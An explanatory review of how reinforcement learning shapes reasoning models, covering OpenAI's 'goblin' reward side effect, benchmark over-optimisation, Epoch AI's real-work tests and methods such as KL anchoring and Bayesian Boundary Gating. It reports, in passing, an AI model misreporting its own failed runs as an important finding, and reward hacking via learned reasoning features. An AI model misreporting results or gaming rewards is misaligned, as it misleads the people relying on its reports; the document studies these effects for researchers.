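To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared responses to the same task that did and did not contain the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses containing these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Nobody had intended to reward mentions of creatures, but they happened to be common in the playful writing that the reward favoured.

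OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as creature words became more common in responses with the instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without them. For example, if mentions doubled from 4% to 8% of Nerdy responses, they might also have doubled from 0.05% to 0.1% of other responses. The second increase is much harder to notice but affects far more users.

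The habit could then pass from one model to the next through a feedback loop. The reward made creature words more frequent in rollouts, and OpenAI used some of those rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. In an invented example, training might raise the share of rollouts that mention a goblin from 1% to 4%. If developers then choose well-rewarded rollouts as fine-tuning examples, goblins might appear in 6% of them. A model that imitates those examples would learn the habit before receiving any reward for it. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

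OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less often once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction telling the model to avoid creature words, which suppressed the habit but did not remove it from the model.

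This is much stronger evidence about a cause than anything available for o3, but it has gaps. The 76.2% figure measures how often the reward favoured creature words, not by how much. The drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking followed a product change, so it does not show what the reward did during training. The most direct test would have been to train a second copy of a model without the reward, but OpenAI did not report doing this. Still, the rise in GPT-5.5 fits the explanation well, because the creature words were in its training data and the personality was not there to prompt them.

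The Nerdy case shows that a behaviour rewarded in one setting can spread to others and persist after developers remove the original setting. It is not evidence that training on hard problems makes a model narrower, because the reward was for style and did not involve hard problems or checking answers.

### Sutskever's two explanations

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever discussed the puzzle of why models did very well on hard evaluations but could fail at simple work. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. His example was a model that is asked to fix a bug and introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises and brings back the first.

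Sutskever offered two possible explanations. The first, which he called the more whimsical, is that reinforcement learning makes models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused". The second is that researchers may create training tasks that resemble the evaluations, because they want the model to look good in them on release day. They can do this because a company has to choose its tasks for reinforcement learning, whereas pretraining uses nearly all the available text. If models also generalise poorly, training on such tasks will raise their evaluation scores much faster than their ability to do other work.

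To illustrate the second explanation, Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and generate variations.

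The second explanation describes over-optimisation by a company instead of a training algorithm. Patel remarked that the real reward hackers might be the researchers. The company measures the model by its benchmark score, and each choice of training tasks moves the model towards a higher score.

Both explanations could be true, but they predict different things about simple tasks. If reinforcement learning itself narrows a model, the model should get worse at some tasks it could do before. If the choice of training tasks is to blame, the model would improve less on work that does not resemble the evaluations, but it need not get worse at anything. Developers could compare the two explanations by testing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on the same everyday tasks.

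Results from small models give some support to the first explanation. For example, backtracking declined after training on logic puzzles. Sutskever offered no measurements for either explanation. He based his account of how companies choose tasks partly on what he had heard, and he said he was not sure how the bug example was possible.

### Benchmarks and Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI has tried to measure the gap between benchmark performance and real work by giving models its own staff's tasks. In its first attempt, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), models available that February failed all three tasks. One model built a working web page for an economic model, but many of the page's predictions differed widely from the original's. Another copied an article into a publishing tool and made up the footnotes.

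In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used a larger set of tasks in October and graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models under test.

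The next round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covered six models in November. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but on Epoch's own work Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

A model can meet an average of 82% of the requirements in each task and still complete no task. If a task has ten independent requirements, their probabilities multiply, as in chains of operations. An 82% chance of meeting each requirement gives about a 14% chance of completing the whole task, and 65% gives about 1%. A moderate difference in the average can therefore become a large difference in how often someone can use the work without corrections.

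The 17-point difference could have more than one cause. OpenAI may have trained Astra on tasks closer to the benchmarks, as Sutskever's second explanation would suggest, but the models may also have different strengths that are not visible in a single index. Lee broke down the index for the previous versions of the two models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. If the newer models have similar profiles, Epoch's tasks may depend more on Fable's strengths than the index does.

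*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of 206 work tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, although it did badly at software engineering. The benchmark had come out only that month, so OpenAI had little chance to train for it. This makes it less likely that Astra does well only on familiar tests.

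Benchmarks may also overstate a model's usefulness when no over-optimisation has occurred. To run them quickly and often, researchers need tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can grade, but much real work has neither. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. A model that has had little practice with messy work could show this pattern even if training damaged none of its abilities.

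The gap is also shrinking quickly in at least one test of paid work. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects and counts a success only if human judges rate the result at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the index first appeared. Because the newer models also had better tools for carrying out the projects, we can't tell from the increase whether developers widened their training tasks, built better models or improved the software around them.

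## Mitigations that restrain each update

Developers can try to prevent over-optimisation by limiting how each update changes the model, without changing the training problems. Some of these methods preserve coverage or raise accuracy in small models. But when Qu and colleagues trained a model on problems it had failed in every attempt, the three methods they tried did not make more of those problems solvable.

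### KL penalties and reference resets

A KL penalty, with coefficient β, discourages any move away from the reference model, so it restrains useful and harmful changes alike. It also takes extra computation, because the reference model must process every rollout.

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning models need the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves it out because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, reply that this applies mostly to models that have not been fine-tuned before. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and a coefficient of 0.0001 reduced its entropy collapse. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training collapsed easily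 without the penalty and that the same coefficient prevented this. However, a coefficient of 0.001 lowered pass@128 in Yue and colleagues' experiment.

A fixed reference can also hold a model back, because the penalty grows as the model moves away and may come to dominate the objective. NVIDIA's ProRL project therefore resets the reference from time to time. Liu and colleagues replaced it with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimiser when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they continued their first run without a reset, its score on Codeforces problems dropped sharply, but it recovered after a reset.

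A reset has nearly the same effect as a weaker penalty. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gets the divisor problem right 40% of the time and β is 0.5. The best policy is then right 83% of the time. If that policy becomes the new reference, the new best policy is right 97% of the time, the same as if β had been 0.25 from the start.

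*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a penalty that weakened on the equivalent schedule. The weakening penalty beat a fixed one but did not match resets. According to the paper, resets work better because they keep the policy near answers that the learned reward model scores accurately. This advantage may not carry over to RLVR, where an exact checker applies the same test to every answer.

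Resets also don't help the model recover what it has already lost. If the latest copy no longer uses a correct method, the new penalty does nothing to bring it back. In Wu and colleagues' count, ProRL-1.5B-v2, from the same project, stopped solving far more problems than it learned to solve. The evidence that resets prolong useful training is imperfect, because Liu and colleagues often changed the data, the reward or the number of rollouts at the same time.

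### Divergences that protect several correct answers

The usual KL penalty averages over the trained model's responses, so a correct method that the model stops using hardly affects the penalty. An alternative is to average over the reference model's responses, which still include that method. Suppose the reference model uses one correct method 75% of the time and another 25% of the time. The table shows both penalties, before multiplying by β, as the trained model stops using the second method.

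| Trained model's use of the second method | Average over the trained model's responses | Average over the reference model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.01% | 0.29 | 1.74 |

The usual penalty levels off at 0.29, so a large enough reward can outweigh it even if the model loses the method completely. The alternative penalty grows without limit. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, suggests penalties based on the base model's responses, or on both models' responses, but does not test them. The base model's responses include mistakes, which such a penalty would also preserve unless the developer removed them first.

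### Entropy bonuses and a higher clipping limit

An entropy bonus adds α times the policy entropy to the objective, which rewards the model for keeping its next-token choices spread out. A fixed α is hard to choose because a small one has no effect and a large one makes entropy rise rapidly. Jin and colleagues switched the bonus on at low entropy and adjusted α during training, raising it by a fixed amount after each step below the target entropy and lowering it after each step above the target.

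DAPO raises the upper clipping limit, which applies to each token separately. The usual limit, with an ε of 0.2, restrains rare tokens much more than common ones. If a correct rollout contains a token that had a probability of 0.01, the update stops reinforcing it once its probability reaches 0.012, a ratio of 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit the limit, which is impossible, so clipping doesn't stop it from rising to 0.999.

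DAPO raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. A token with a probability of 1% can then reach 1.28% in one batch. If it rose to the limit in every batch, it would reach 50% in 16 batches instead of 22. DAPO keeps the lower limit because loosening it would let updates push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero.

*DAPO* added its changes to GRPO one at a time, and together they raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 50%. Raising the clipping limit added only two points, which is less than one of the exam's 30 problems. The largest gain, eight points, came from replacing problems whose rollouts were all correct or all wrong, though the order of the additions may have affected each gain.

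More entropy does not always help. Liu and colleagues found that tightening the lower limit raised entropy but gave worse results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which deliberately lowering entropy improved performance. A possible reason is that much of the uncertainty is in wrong answers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared correct and incorrect rollouts on the same problems and found that token entropy was higher in the incorrect ones in all 12 models. An entropy bonus can therefore preserve the uncertainty in wrong answers as well as alternative solutions.

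### Restraining the tokens that lower entropy most

Under Cui and colleagues' covariance formula, a token contributes most to the fall in entropy when its log-probability and advantage are both far above average or both far below. They found that a small share of tokens accounts for much of the fall, and proposed two narrower controls that restrain updates on those tokens.

Clip-Cov randomly selects a few tokens with high covariance and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov selects the tokens with the highest covariance and penalises changes in their probabilities. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists a KL-Cov setting that selects 0.02% of tokens.

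Cui and colleagues give their results in verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of the training library verl. On Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks was 39.1% with GRPO, 39.8% with a higher clipping limit, 41.7% with Clip-Cov and 41.1% with KL-Cov. On Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 45.2%, 46.5%, 50.6% and 51.6%. (These are plain averages of the published scores, and differ slightly from the averages printed on the page.)

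Jin and colleagues instead apply a weight λ to the loss on all tokens with positive advantages, since these tokens cause most of the collapse in entropy. The weight starts at 0. After each step, it rises by 0.05 if entropy is above a target of 0.2 and falls by 0.05 if entropy is below it, staying between 0 and 1. The model therefore learns only from failures at first, and correct rollouts gain weight while entropy is above the target.

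### Learning mainly from failures

Zhu and colleagues (2025) also reduce the weight of correct rollouts. Their method, W-REINFORCE, does this for all positive samples throughout training, according to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). That paper's experiments confirm Jin and colleagues' finding that rewarded rollouts lower entropy and penalised ones keep it high.

In the divisor example, the two correct methods start at probabilities of 0.3 for factorising and 0.1 for listing. Rewarding one rollout that used factorising, with an advantage of 1, raises the logit for factorising by 0.7η and lowers the logit for listing by 0.1η. Penalising one mistaken rollout, with an advantage of −1, raises both logits, by 0.3η for factorising and 0.1η for listing. Both correct methods then become more likely, although the more common one still gets the larger increase.

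A model trained only with penalties never receives direct reinforcement for a good solution. Penalising one wrong answer also moves probability to other wrong answers if they were already likely under the model.

### A comparison on one model

Jin and colleagues compared these controls in their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using four updates per batch. The programming scores come from LiveCodeBench.

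| Training | Final entropy | Mathematics, one attempt | Mathematics, pass@64 | Programming, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.7% | 6.3% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 5.9% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 7.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% |
| Lower weight on positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 6.9% |
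| No positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% | 3.6% |

All the controls raised pass@64 in mathematics, but none raised single-attempt accuracy by as much as a percentage point. Ordinary GRPO with one update per batch reached a pass@64 of 74.4%, so reusing each batch less often gave most of the same gain.

The controls also reduced the gains in programming, which the mathematics scores do not measure. GRPO alone raised programming accuracy from 3.6% to 12.4%, although the training included no programming problems. With the controls, accuracy was 7.9% or lower, and training without positive advantages produced no gain. Clip-Cov had the same pass@64 as GRPO, 34.6%, so the model could still solve about as many programming problems, but less reliably.

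To test whether covariance was a good way to choose tokens, Jin and colleagues instead removed the same share of positive-advantage tokens at random. Single-attempt accuracy in mathematics was 44.9%, almost the same as with Clip-Cov, but pass@64 was 2.7 points lower, at 73.1%. Choosing tokens by covariance may therefore help coverage, though the difference comes from single runs.

### Do the controls preserve different methods?

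A model can keep a high pass@k while losing some of its ways of solving a problem. Yu and colleagues tested for this loss by training Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with six methods, including GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. A judge model grouped correct solutions by strategy, and people checked a sample of the groupings. The team measured variety as the effective number of strategies, which is e raised to the entropy of the strategy shares. Two equally used strategies count as 2 and a 90/10 split counts as 1.38, so a model that moved from the first to the second would keep 69% of its variety.

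All the methods reduced variety somewhat. The 3-billion-parameter models kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of it, and the 7-billion-parameter models between 85.9% and 96.2%. Models that kept more variety usually had a higher pass@64, but the evidence for a link is weak because there were only five or six models of each size.

Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy for the smaller model, and KL-Cov had the highest for the larger one. Each result came from one training run, and the differences often amounted to a few correct answers.

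Clip-Cov also failed badly in the larger model. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, accuracy on MATH-500 problems fell from 60.8% to 0.2%. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. By then nearly every rollout failed, so most updates contained no reward signal to help the model recover. *What Broke & Why* reports better results with Clip-Cov when training a model to use tools. Entropy settled at about 0.73 and slowly declined to 0.64. Clip-Cov can keep entropy steady, but a developer still needs to watch response length and the share of failed groups.

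### Rewarding pass@k directly

Instead of controlling entropy, a developer can make pass@k the training objective. Qu and colleagues used a version by Walder and Karkhanis (2025). For n rollouts of which c are correct, it gives each rollout the weight

correct: k/n

wrong: (k/n) × [1 − C(n − 1 − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)]

Here C counts combinations, as in the pass@k estimator. A wrong rollout gets some credit because a set of k attempts that includes it still succeeds if another attempt in the set is correct. The table gives the weights for eight rollouts and k = 4.

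| Correct rollouts | Weight of a correct rollout | Weight of a wrong rollout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

With k = 1, the difference is 0.125 whenever a group contains both correct and wrong rollouts. Setting k to 4 therefore strengthens learning from a group's only correct rollout and nearly stops learning once half the rollouts are correct. This targets the extra sharpening that raises pass@1 without adding coverage, but it leaves the model less reliable on a single attempt than it could have been.

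If k equals the number of rollouts, every rollout in a group with at least one success gets the same weight, so subtracting the group mean leaves no signal.

### Protecting problems near the edge of a model's ability

The methods described so far apply the same rule to every problem, but Zhou (July 2026) argues that only some problems need protection. Zhou calls it pass@k inversion when training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k below the base model's at large k. The main losses should occur on "boundary" problems, which the base model solves in between about 0.2% and 10% of attempts. Zhou sets the lower limit by requiring that the base model have more than a 40% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

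Sharpening is useful on easier problems, where the most common answer is often already correct, and there is little coverage to lose on problems the base model practically never solves. On boundary problems, which the base model solves only rarely, training can destroy the correct solution. At a success rate of 1%, most groups of eight samples contain no correct solution to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the shared weights, and the model may lose the solution before training reinforces it.

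Zhou's method, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, samples eight rollouts from the base model for each problem. If at least one is correct, the problem gets ordinary GRPO training. If none is correct, the model gets no reward for that problem, only a KL penalty for moving away from the base model's responses to it. Zhou repeats the sampling every 100 steps, which adds about 1% to the number of rollouts.

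Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems from Omni-MATH, with three runs of each method. On held-out problems, the base model had a pass@1 of 10.2% and a pass@256 of 69.1%. GRPO raised pass@1 to 25.1% but lowered pass@256 to 68.3%. Anchoring raised both, to 29.0% and 73.0%, and its advantage over GRPO was almost the same in all three pairs of runs.

Zhou also compared anchoring with simpler alternatives, using one run of each.

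| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.0% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, stopped at step 300 of 1,000 | 25.0% | 70.2% |
| KL penalty on every problem | 23.8% | 70.3% |
| Entropy bonus on every problem | 22.9% | 70.8% |
| Protected problems left out | 26.7% | 70.5% |
| Anchoring 70% of problems at random | 22.4% | 69.7% |
| Anchoring by base-model success | 28.8% | 73.2% |

Uniform penalties preserved some coverage but reduced accuracy, as Zhou predicted. Leaving out the protected problems improved both scores, so part of the benefit came from not training on them. Stopping early also helped, without reducing accuracy. But Zhou tried only one setting of each alternative, and a better-chosen penalty or bonus might have narrowed the gap.

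The evidence that boundary problems account for the losses is less clear. In a separate set of 3,000 problems, GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems that the base model could solve, and anchoring lost 91. However, the appendix gives only 201 losses for GRPO across all problems, so the two counts contradict each other if they cover the same set.

The rule is also rough. It usually protects a problem with a 5% success rate, but it also protects every problem that the base model cannot solve. In total, it protected about 70% of the problems. Anchoring did not change the number of correct answers on problems that the base model cannot solve.

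Chen and colleagues had recommended nearly the opposite. They raised pass@256 by training only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, the kind Zhou removes from reward training. Both methods limit sharpening: Chen and colleagues leave out solved problems, while Zhou ties the model to its earlier behaviour on unsolved ones. Comparing the two rules on the same model would show which matters more.

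### Why these methods fail on unsolved problems

Qu and colleagues tested whether methods that encourage exploration could help Qwen3-4B-Instruct solve the problems it had failed in all 128 attempts. During training, they measured how many problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

An entropy bonus combined with a KL penalty left the number of solvable problems close to that of ordinary training. Entropy rose sharply early in the run, and the model did not recover. Raising the upper clipping limit also failed to make more problems solvable, and it caused entropy to explode. Objectives that rewarded pass@k did worse than ordinary training on both pass@1 and the number of solvable problems, and their results worsened as k increased.

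The effect of looser clipping is surprising because loosening is supposed to help a model learn from rare successes. Qu and colleagues suggest that one update is too small to teach the model a whole unlikely solution. Instead, the update raises the probability of some tokens in that solution, often words such as "wait" and "maybe" that can be followed by many different continuations, and makes the model less confident in its usual choices. The next rollouts are then more random but no closer to a solution. This explanation fits the rise in entropy, though Qu and colleagues did not test it separately.

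The decline with pass@k objectives may have more than one cause. Qu and colleagues argue that giving credit to wrong rollouts weakens the contrast with rare correct ones. They also usually sampled eight rollouts per problem. If k was also 8, all the rollouts in a group would have had equal weights, leaving the model almost nothing to learn from.

The experiments cover one model and a few settings, and Qu and colleagues note that the results depended strongly on the clipping limit. They did not test Clip-Cov, lower weights on positive advantages or anchoring, but those methods also cannot reward a correct solution that never appears in the rollouts. Clipping and reweighting only change how much the model learns from a rollout, so they cannot help when all eight rollouts fail and every advantage is zero. The novelty bonus for puzzle training has the same limit, because it applies only to correct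 rollouts.

An entropy bonus can still change the model when every rollout fails, but it encourages variety at every token, including those the model already gets right. Suppose a solution needs one unusual idea, which the model has 1% of the time, and nine routine steps, which it gets right 90% of the time each. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.39%. If more randomness raises the chance of the idea to 5% but lowers accuracy on each routine step to 80%, the chance of success rises to 0.67%. With 30 routine steps, the same change lowers it from 0.042% to 0.006%. Extra variety can therefore make a first success less likely when solutions are long, because more steps can go wrong.

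Preserving diversity is easier than finding new solutions, because the correct solutions are already among the model's responses and training only has to avoid removing them. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, an anchor to the base model can keep that rate from falling to zero. The anchor also preserves a success rate of one in a million, but at that rate the model will almost certainly never earn a reward. The developer then has to make a correct rollout more likely before any reward arrives, for example by giving the model a hint.

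## Mitigations that change the problems or add hints

Developers can also keep the update rule and change what the model trains on. Leaving out problems that the model no longer learns from limits sharpening. Adding a hint to a problem that the model otherwise never solves can help it produce a first correct rollout.

### Filtering by difficulty

A difficulty filter keeps the problems on which some rollouts succeed and others fail, because GRPO learns nothing from the rest. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b eight times on each of about 78,000 mathematics problems from public datasets, with up to 32,000 tokens per rollout. The model solved just over 81% of them every time and 6.3% never, so only 12.2% gave mixed results.

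Training on the whole collection raised the model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 61.2% to 62.3%. Training only on problems with mixed results raised it to 67.0%. But Lu and colleagues limited responses to 16,000 tokens, both in training and in this test. When they allowed 32,000 tokens, the model trained on the filtered problems scored 72.0%, below the starting model's 75.9%. Much of the gain probably came from learning to finish within 16,000 tokens.

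Filtering does not always help even under the training limit. In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without a filter. Average pass@1 over seven mathematics benchmarks was 47.9% with the filter and 49.3% without it.

A filter can also be too strict if it removes problems that the model solves only occasionally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* compared training sets of problems that the starting model had solved at least once in two, four or eight attempts. Allowing more attempts adds harder problems to the set, and accuracy almost always rose as the set grew.

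How hard a problem is depends on the model and its token limit, so developers have to repeat the filtering for each model and limit. When Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-5-nano with gpt-oss-120b, 32% of 15,470 problems moved between the groups "never solved", "sometimes solved" and "always solved". Raising gpt-oss-120b's limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share it never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%.

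### Curricula

A fixed filter goes out of date as the model improves. A curriculum moves from easier to harder problems during training, in the hope that practice on the easier ones will help the model solve the harder ones. If this raises the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 5%, the share of groups of eight rollouts with at least one success rises from 8% to 34%, so the model can learn from that problem about four times as often.

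Easier problems do not always have this effect. Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a mix of hard and easier problems. The model ended up solving even fewer hard problems when it had already solved the easier ones about 60% of the time than when it had solved them about 30% of the time. Because they trained on the easy and hard problems together, ray interference could have hidden a benefit of moving gradually from easy to hard. The content of the easier problems also matters. Wang, Li and colleagues' models learned to complete chains of operations after practising each operation on its own, so a curriculum probably works best when its early problems contain steps that the later ones need.

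### Stopping early and Bayesian Boundary Gating

In the overtraining experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, coverage kept falling after accuracy had levelled off. The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy levels off. Chen and colleagues tested this by using the epoch 5 checkpoint from a 20-epoch run with W-REINFORCE, which gives correct rollouts less weight. In another run, they trained for all 20 epochs but skipped any problem the model had just solved in at least six of eight rollouts.

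They also proposed a more detailed rule, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), in June 2026. It estimates how much each problem can still add to coverage and weights the problem's update accordingly. This contribution depends on the problem's success rate p, which the developer does not know, so BBG starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After m successes in n rollouts, Bayes' rule gives the distribution Beta(m + 1, n − m + 1), with mean (m + 1)/(n + 2). After eight failures in eight rollouts, the mean is 10% rather than zero, because a model that can solve a problem will often fail eight times by chance.

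The value of a problem is the average over that distribution of k(1 − p)^(k−1), the gain in pass@k per unit gain in p. With no successes, this simplifies to

value = k(n + 1) / (n + k)

The main experiments use eight rollouts and k = 16, which gives a value of 16 × 9 / 24 = 6. The table shows how quickly this value falls when some rollouts succeed.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Estimated value | Relative weight in training |
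|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 67% |
| 1 | 2.09 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.66 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.19 | 2% |
| 4 or more | below 0.05 | 0 (skipped) |

The choice of k matters. With k = 256, problems with no successes would get 97% of the weight.

BBG measures how much coverage would grow if the success rate rose, but not how likely an update is to raise it. A problem that the model will never solve therefore gets the highest weight. The assumption that all success rates are equally likely also fits some datasets badly, including the collection in which gpt-oss-120b solved most of the problems on every attempt.

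Chen and colleagues applied BBG on top of W-REINFORCE. The table compares it with the simpler remedies.

| Training | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | Minerva, pass@1 | Minerva, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| W-REINFORCE, 20 epochs | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| W-REINFORCE, stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
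| W-REINFORCE, skipping problems with 6 or more successes | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |
| BBG, 20 epochs | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

BBG kept the starting model's coverage on both benchmarks while retaining most of the gain in accuracy. On MATH-500, pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 96.6%. On AIME 2025, it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is a difference of only three problems, so the evidence that BBG preserves coverage is stronger than the evidence that it expands coverage.

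However, BBG was less accurate than GRPO on a single attempt. Its pass@1 was 37.1% on OlympiadBench and 75.6% on MATH-500, against 39.6% and 77.5% for GRPO. Each result comes from one run. The simple rule of skipping problems with six or more successes did nearly as well as BBG on Minerva coverage. BBG also needs rollouts on every problem to determine which to skip, so it saves computation only on the updates.

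### How a model can learn from eight failures

Chen and colleagues also raised pass@256 by training only on groups in which all eight rollouts had failed. GRPO would have produced no update from those groups because it subtracts the group's mean reward. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong rollout a reward of −1 and did not subtract the mean, so training made each failed rollout less likely.

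Such an update penalises wrong answers without indicating the correct one. Suppose a model gives wrong answers A and B 60% and 39.9% of the time, and the correct answer 0.1% of the time. In the simplified model with one logit per answer, penalising a rollout that gave A lowers A's logit by 0.4η, raises B's by 0.399η and raises the correct answer's by 0.001η. Nearly all the probability that A loses goes to B. Over many failed groups, the effects of penalising A and B mostly cancel out, and the correct answer's logit rises by only about 0.001η per rollout. If the correct answer had zero probability, its logit would not rise at all.

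The method probably works because the model can already solve many of these problems occasionally, even though it failed in all eight training rollouts. Penalising its usual mistakes can make the rare correct solutions more likely, and learning to avoid a common mistake may also help on other problems.

In the experiment, the researchers re-sorted the problems at each step and left out of the update any group that contained a success. The model therefore never received direct reinforcement for a correct solution. This prevented sharpening, but it also stopped the model from building on its successes. BBG keeps problems with one to three successes so that the model can build on them.

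*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested another way to learn from groups whose rollouts all earned the same reward. The method ranked these rollouts by how strongly they activated "reasoning" features found by a sparse autoencoder. It also used those features to adjust the weights of individual tokens. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 38.4%, against 36.7% for ordinary training on the full set. However, in these groups a learned score replaces the exact checker. The features respond to words typical of reasoning, so a model trained for longer could learn to produce those words without reasoning.

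### Starting from part of a known solution

Privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), which Qu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, gives the model the beginning of a correct solution and lets it find the rest. "Privileged" refers to information that the model has only during training, and "on-policy" means that it learns from its own rollouts. The method has four steps:

1. Collect hard problems that already have a written solution. Qu and colleagues used their set of 256 hard problems for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.
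2. Cut each solution at several evenly spaced points and find the shortest opening from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. Make a second version of the problem that includes this opening and tells the model to study it and continue from where it stops.
4. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted versions.

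The model never learns to reproduce the opening. It earns rewards only for what it writes after the opening, and it gets no hint when tested.

Training on the hinted version of a problem helps a model solve the unhinted version because the two share their later steps. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding the right opening idea and a 2% chance of finishing correctly from there, so it solves the problem 0.1% of the time. Training on the hinted version raises its chance of finishing to 60%. Its chance of finding the idea is still 5%, but it now solves the unhinted problem 3% of the time. The chance that a group of eight unhinted rollouts contains a success rises from 0.8% to 22%, and ordinary training can then reinforce the whole solution.

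For this to work, unhinted rollouts have to reach a point from which the model has learned to continue. Qu and colleagues argue that reasoning models make this easier by going back over earlier steps. A model that restates or rechecks the hint practises reasoning closer to the start of the problem. To test this, they told the model to use the hint without repeating or referring to it. The model then solved more of the hinted problems but did worse on the unhinted ones. This supports their explanation, although the instruction may also have affected the rollouts in other ways.

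The paper highlights a run that raised pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 48% to 58% and pass@16 from 77% to 83%. The training set for this run also contained 256 easy problems, and training on the same set without hints gave 57% and 82.5%, so most of the gain did not come from the hints. The table shows what hints added to three training sets. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, which is usually harder than AIME.

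| Training problems | Hard set, pass@16, without → with hints | AIME 2025, pass@1, without → with hints | HMMT 2025, pass@1, without → with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 32.9% → 42.5% | 49.6% → 53.1% | 31.0% → 37.8% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 23.8% → 38.9% | 57.2% → 58.8% | 37.2% → 38.1% |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy | 25.1% → 36.4% | 61.9% → 62.0% | 37.0% → 40.5% |

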